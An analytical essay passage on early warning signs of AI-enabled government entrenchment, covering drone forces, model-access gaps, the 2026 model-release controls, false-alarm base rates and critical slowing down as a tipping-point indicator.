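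The first sign is the most serious but could come very late. Suppose Velmara's government needs 30 officers to agree before a battalion will move on parliament, and then replaces the battalion with drones that one commander and five operators can run. The number of people who could refuse drops from 30 to six. Opponents may be unable to reverse this once the drones are in service, so they should watch the purchase contract and the rules on who commands the force.

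A gap between a developer's internal and public models often has an innocent explanation, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release. A delay looks more worrying if the president's staff can use the model in the meantime but legislators and auditors can't. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because the same lead means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

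Secret changes are the hardest to observe. Developers constantly revise their models' instructions for ordinary reasons, so to detect secret ones, a government would need to require someone outside the operating agency to approve and record each change. A lack of known secret changes is reassuring only where someone was able to detect them.

The removal of auditors is easier to see. The inspectors general whom Trump fired oversaw agencies rather than AI models, but similar officials would probably be among the first to hear about misuse of a government system. A removal is not always a warning sign, though, since an auditor may be fired for doing the job badly.

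### What two disputes in 2026 suggest

The Pentagon declared Anthropic's AI a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". By the test of Levitsky and his coauthors, it suggests that companies too are punished for opposing the government, and other developers may decide not to oppose it.

But Anthropic refused in public, went to court and won one of two rulings. A government also has ordinary reasons to want suppliers that won't restrict lawful military operations. The dispute therefore shows that one way to reverse entrenchment is under pressure but still open. Worse signs would be other developers quietly dropping their own limits on domestic surveillance, or the Pentagon ignoring a final ruling against it.

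The government's control over model releases is harder to interpret. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

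Some government review is reasonable if a model could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. A 30-day lead is also short. On METR's trend, the length of tasks a model can do grows by about a fifth in that time. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and nothing in that episode shows that officials wanted to keep the models for themselves.

The secrecy is more troubling. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If the executive uses unpublished rules to decide who may use the best models, it could favor friendly companies or delay the tools its critics use. The controls would look much less dangerous if the government published its criteria, developers could appeal to a court, and Congress could test each model at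 the same time as the executive.

### Most alarms would be false

Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when the thing it warns of is rare. Suppose that 2 percent of the countries under watch are close to a point of no return, and that a sign appears in 90 percent of these and in 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 are close to that point, and the sign appears in 18 of them. It also appears in 98 of the other 980, so only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 percent, are correct.

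| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16% |
| Two independent signs of this quality both appear | 62% |
| The sign misfires in only 1 percent of the other cases | 65% |
| The base rate is 8 percent | 44% |

Late signs tend to give fewer false alarms, but they leave less time to act. Combining early signs would help reduce false alarms, but those signs are rarely independent. For example, a president who fires auditors is also more likely to deny Congress access to AI, and the evidence for both may come from the same newspaper story.

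The 8 percent in the last row is the average chance Bright Line Watch's experts gave in July 2026 that US leaders in 2032 can't be voted out and face no real checks. It is probably too high as a base rate for irreversible rule. Some such regimes fall anyway, and Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts of specific events because they have been too pessimistic.

Researchers haven't agreed on a historical base rate for how often democratic backsliding ends in breakdown. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) argues that democracies that backslide have survived more often than they have broken down. V-Dem's research on U-turns found that declines since 1994 more often ended in breakdown, but it left out milder declines, and countries later reversed about half of those breakdowns.

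False alarms also do harm. Levitsky and colleagues warn against fatalism as well as complacency, because people who think it is too late stop organizing and voting. An alarm with a 16 percent chance of being right can still justify a modest, reversible response, such as a demand for records or a 60-day freeze, but it is much too weak to justify banning a party.

### Would a political system slow down before it tips?

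Ecologists and physicists have a more general warning sign called critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) explains it with a ball that takes longer and longer to settle back into place after a push. The ball is usually pictured in a bowl whose sides are flattening, so small pushes also move it further. Regular measurements of its position would show larger swings, and each measurement would be more like the one before.

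A simple version of the mathematics is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + shock

where x is the distance from normal and a is the share of a disturbance that remains a month later. The variance of x is s²/(1 − a²), where s² is the variance of the shocks. If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one month. If a rises to 0.9, that takes almost seven months, and the variance is about four times as large. At a = 1 the system no longer returns to normal.

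Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, report such slowing in support for American parties across the nine presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. They also found that after a party's popularity collapsed, making the party as attractive as before did not bring its supporters back. But nine elections provide very little data for detecting a trend in recovery times.

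The method has problems even outside politics. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down first, that slowing can occur without a shift, and that it is hard to detect even when it happens. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems with warning signs other than slowing.

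The method is even harder to apply to politics. It needs frequent measurements, but V-Dem's are annual, and its election scores stay fixed between elections, which makes them look sluggish even in a healthy country. People may also hide their opinions, as Kuran argues, so public support for a ruler can look steady until it collapses. An automated army that enters service on a particular day may produce no statistical warning beforehand. Slowing also wouldn't show what kind of change was coming, since a dictatorship close to revolution might slow down just as a failing democracy does.

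The basic idea may still be useful for something that can be measured often, such as how long agencies take to obey court orders. If the typical delay grew from five days to sixty over two years, the courts would be getting weaker even if the government eventually obeyed every ruling. This use of the idea is an inference, and officials could hide the delay by complying only on paper.

### Signs that the window is still open

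The best evidence that rulers can still be removed is an event they would have prevented if they could, such as an election defeat that they accept. Holding elections isn't enough, because many dictators do that. Orbán's defeat in Hungary showed that he could be removed, though many people had thought his regime secure. Even harsh repression doesn't show that elections can no longer remove a ruler. In India, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975, jailed 676 opposition politicians within a day and censored the press. Many opposition leaders were still in prison when she called an election in 1977, yet the opposition won and she left office.

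Unpunished refusals are another good sign, such as when an official declines an unlawful order and still has the same job a year later. So are lawsuits by large law firms that also want government work, because these firms have the most to lose.

For AI, it would be encouraging if auditors published findings that embarrassed the government and kept their access, or if an army replaced its main AI supplier without much disruption. An agency could also switch off its AI systems for a week each year and have its staff do the work. If they managed, the agency would still have people who could refuse an order, and a later government could withdraw the systems. If they failed, the agency would find out while it could still hire and train replacements.

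In the United States, the new Congress can run a similar test in 2027 by demanding the rules behind the controls on model releases. If the administration hands them over, even after a court fight, Congress can still check its power. If the administration defies both Congress and a final court order, that would be a worse sign than anything in V-Dem's scores for 2025.
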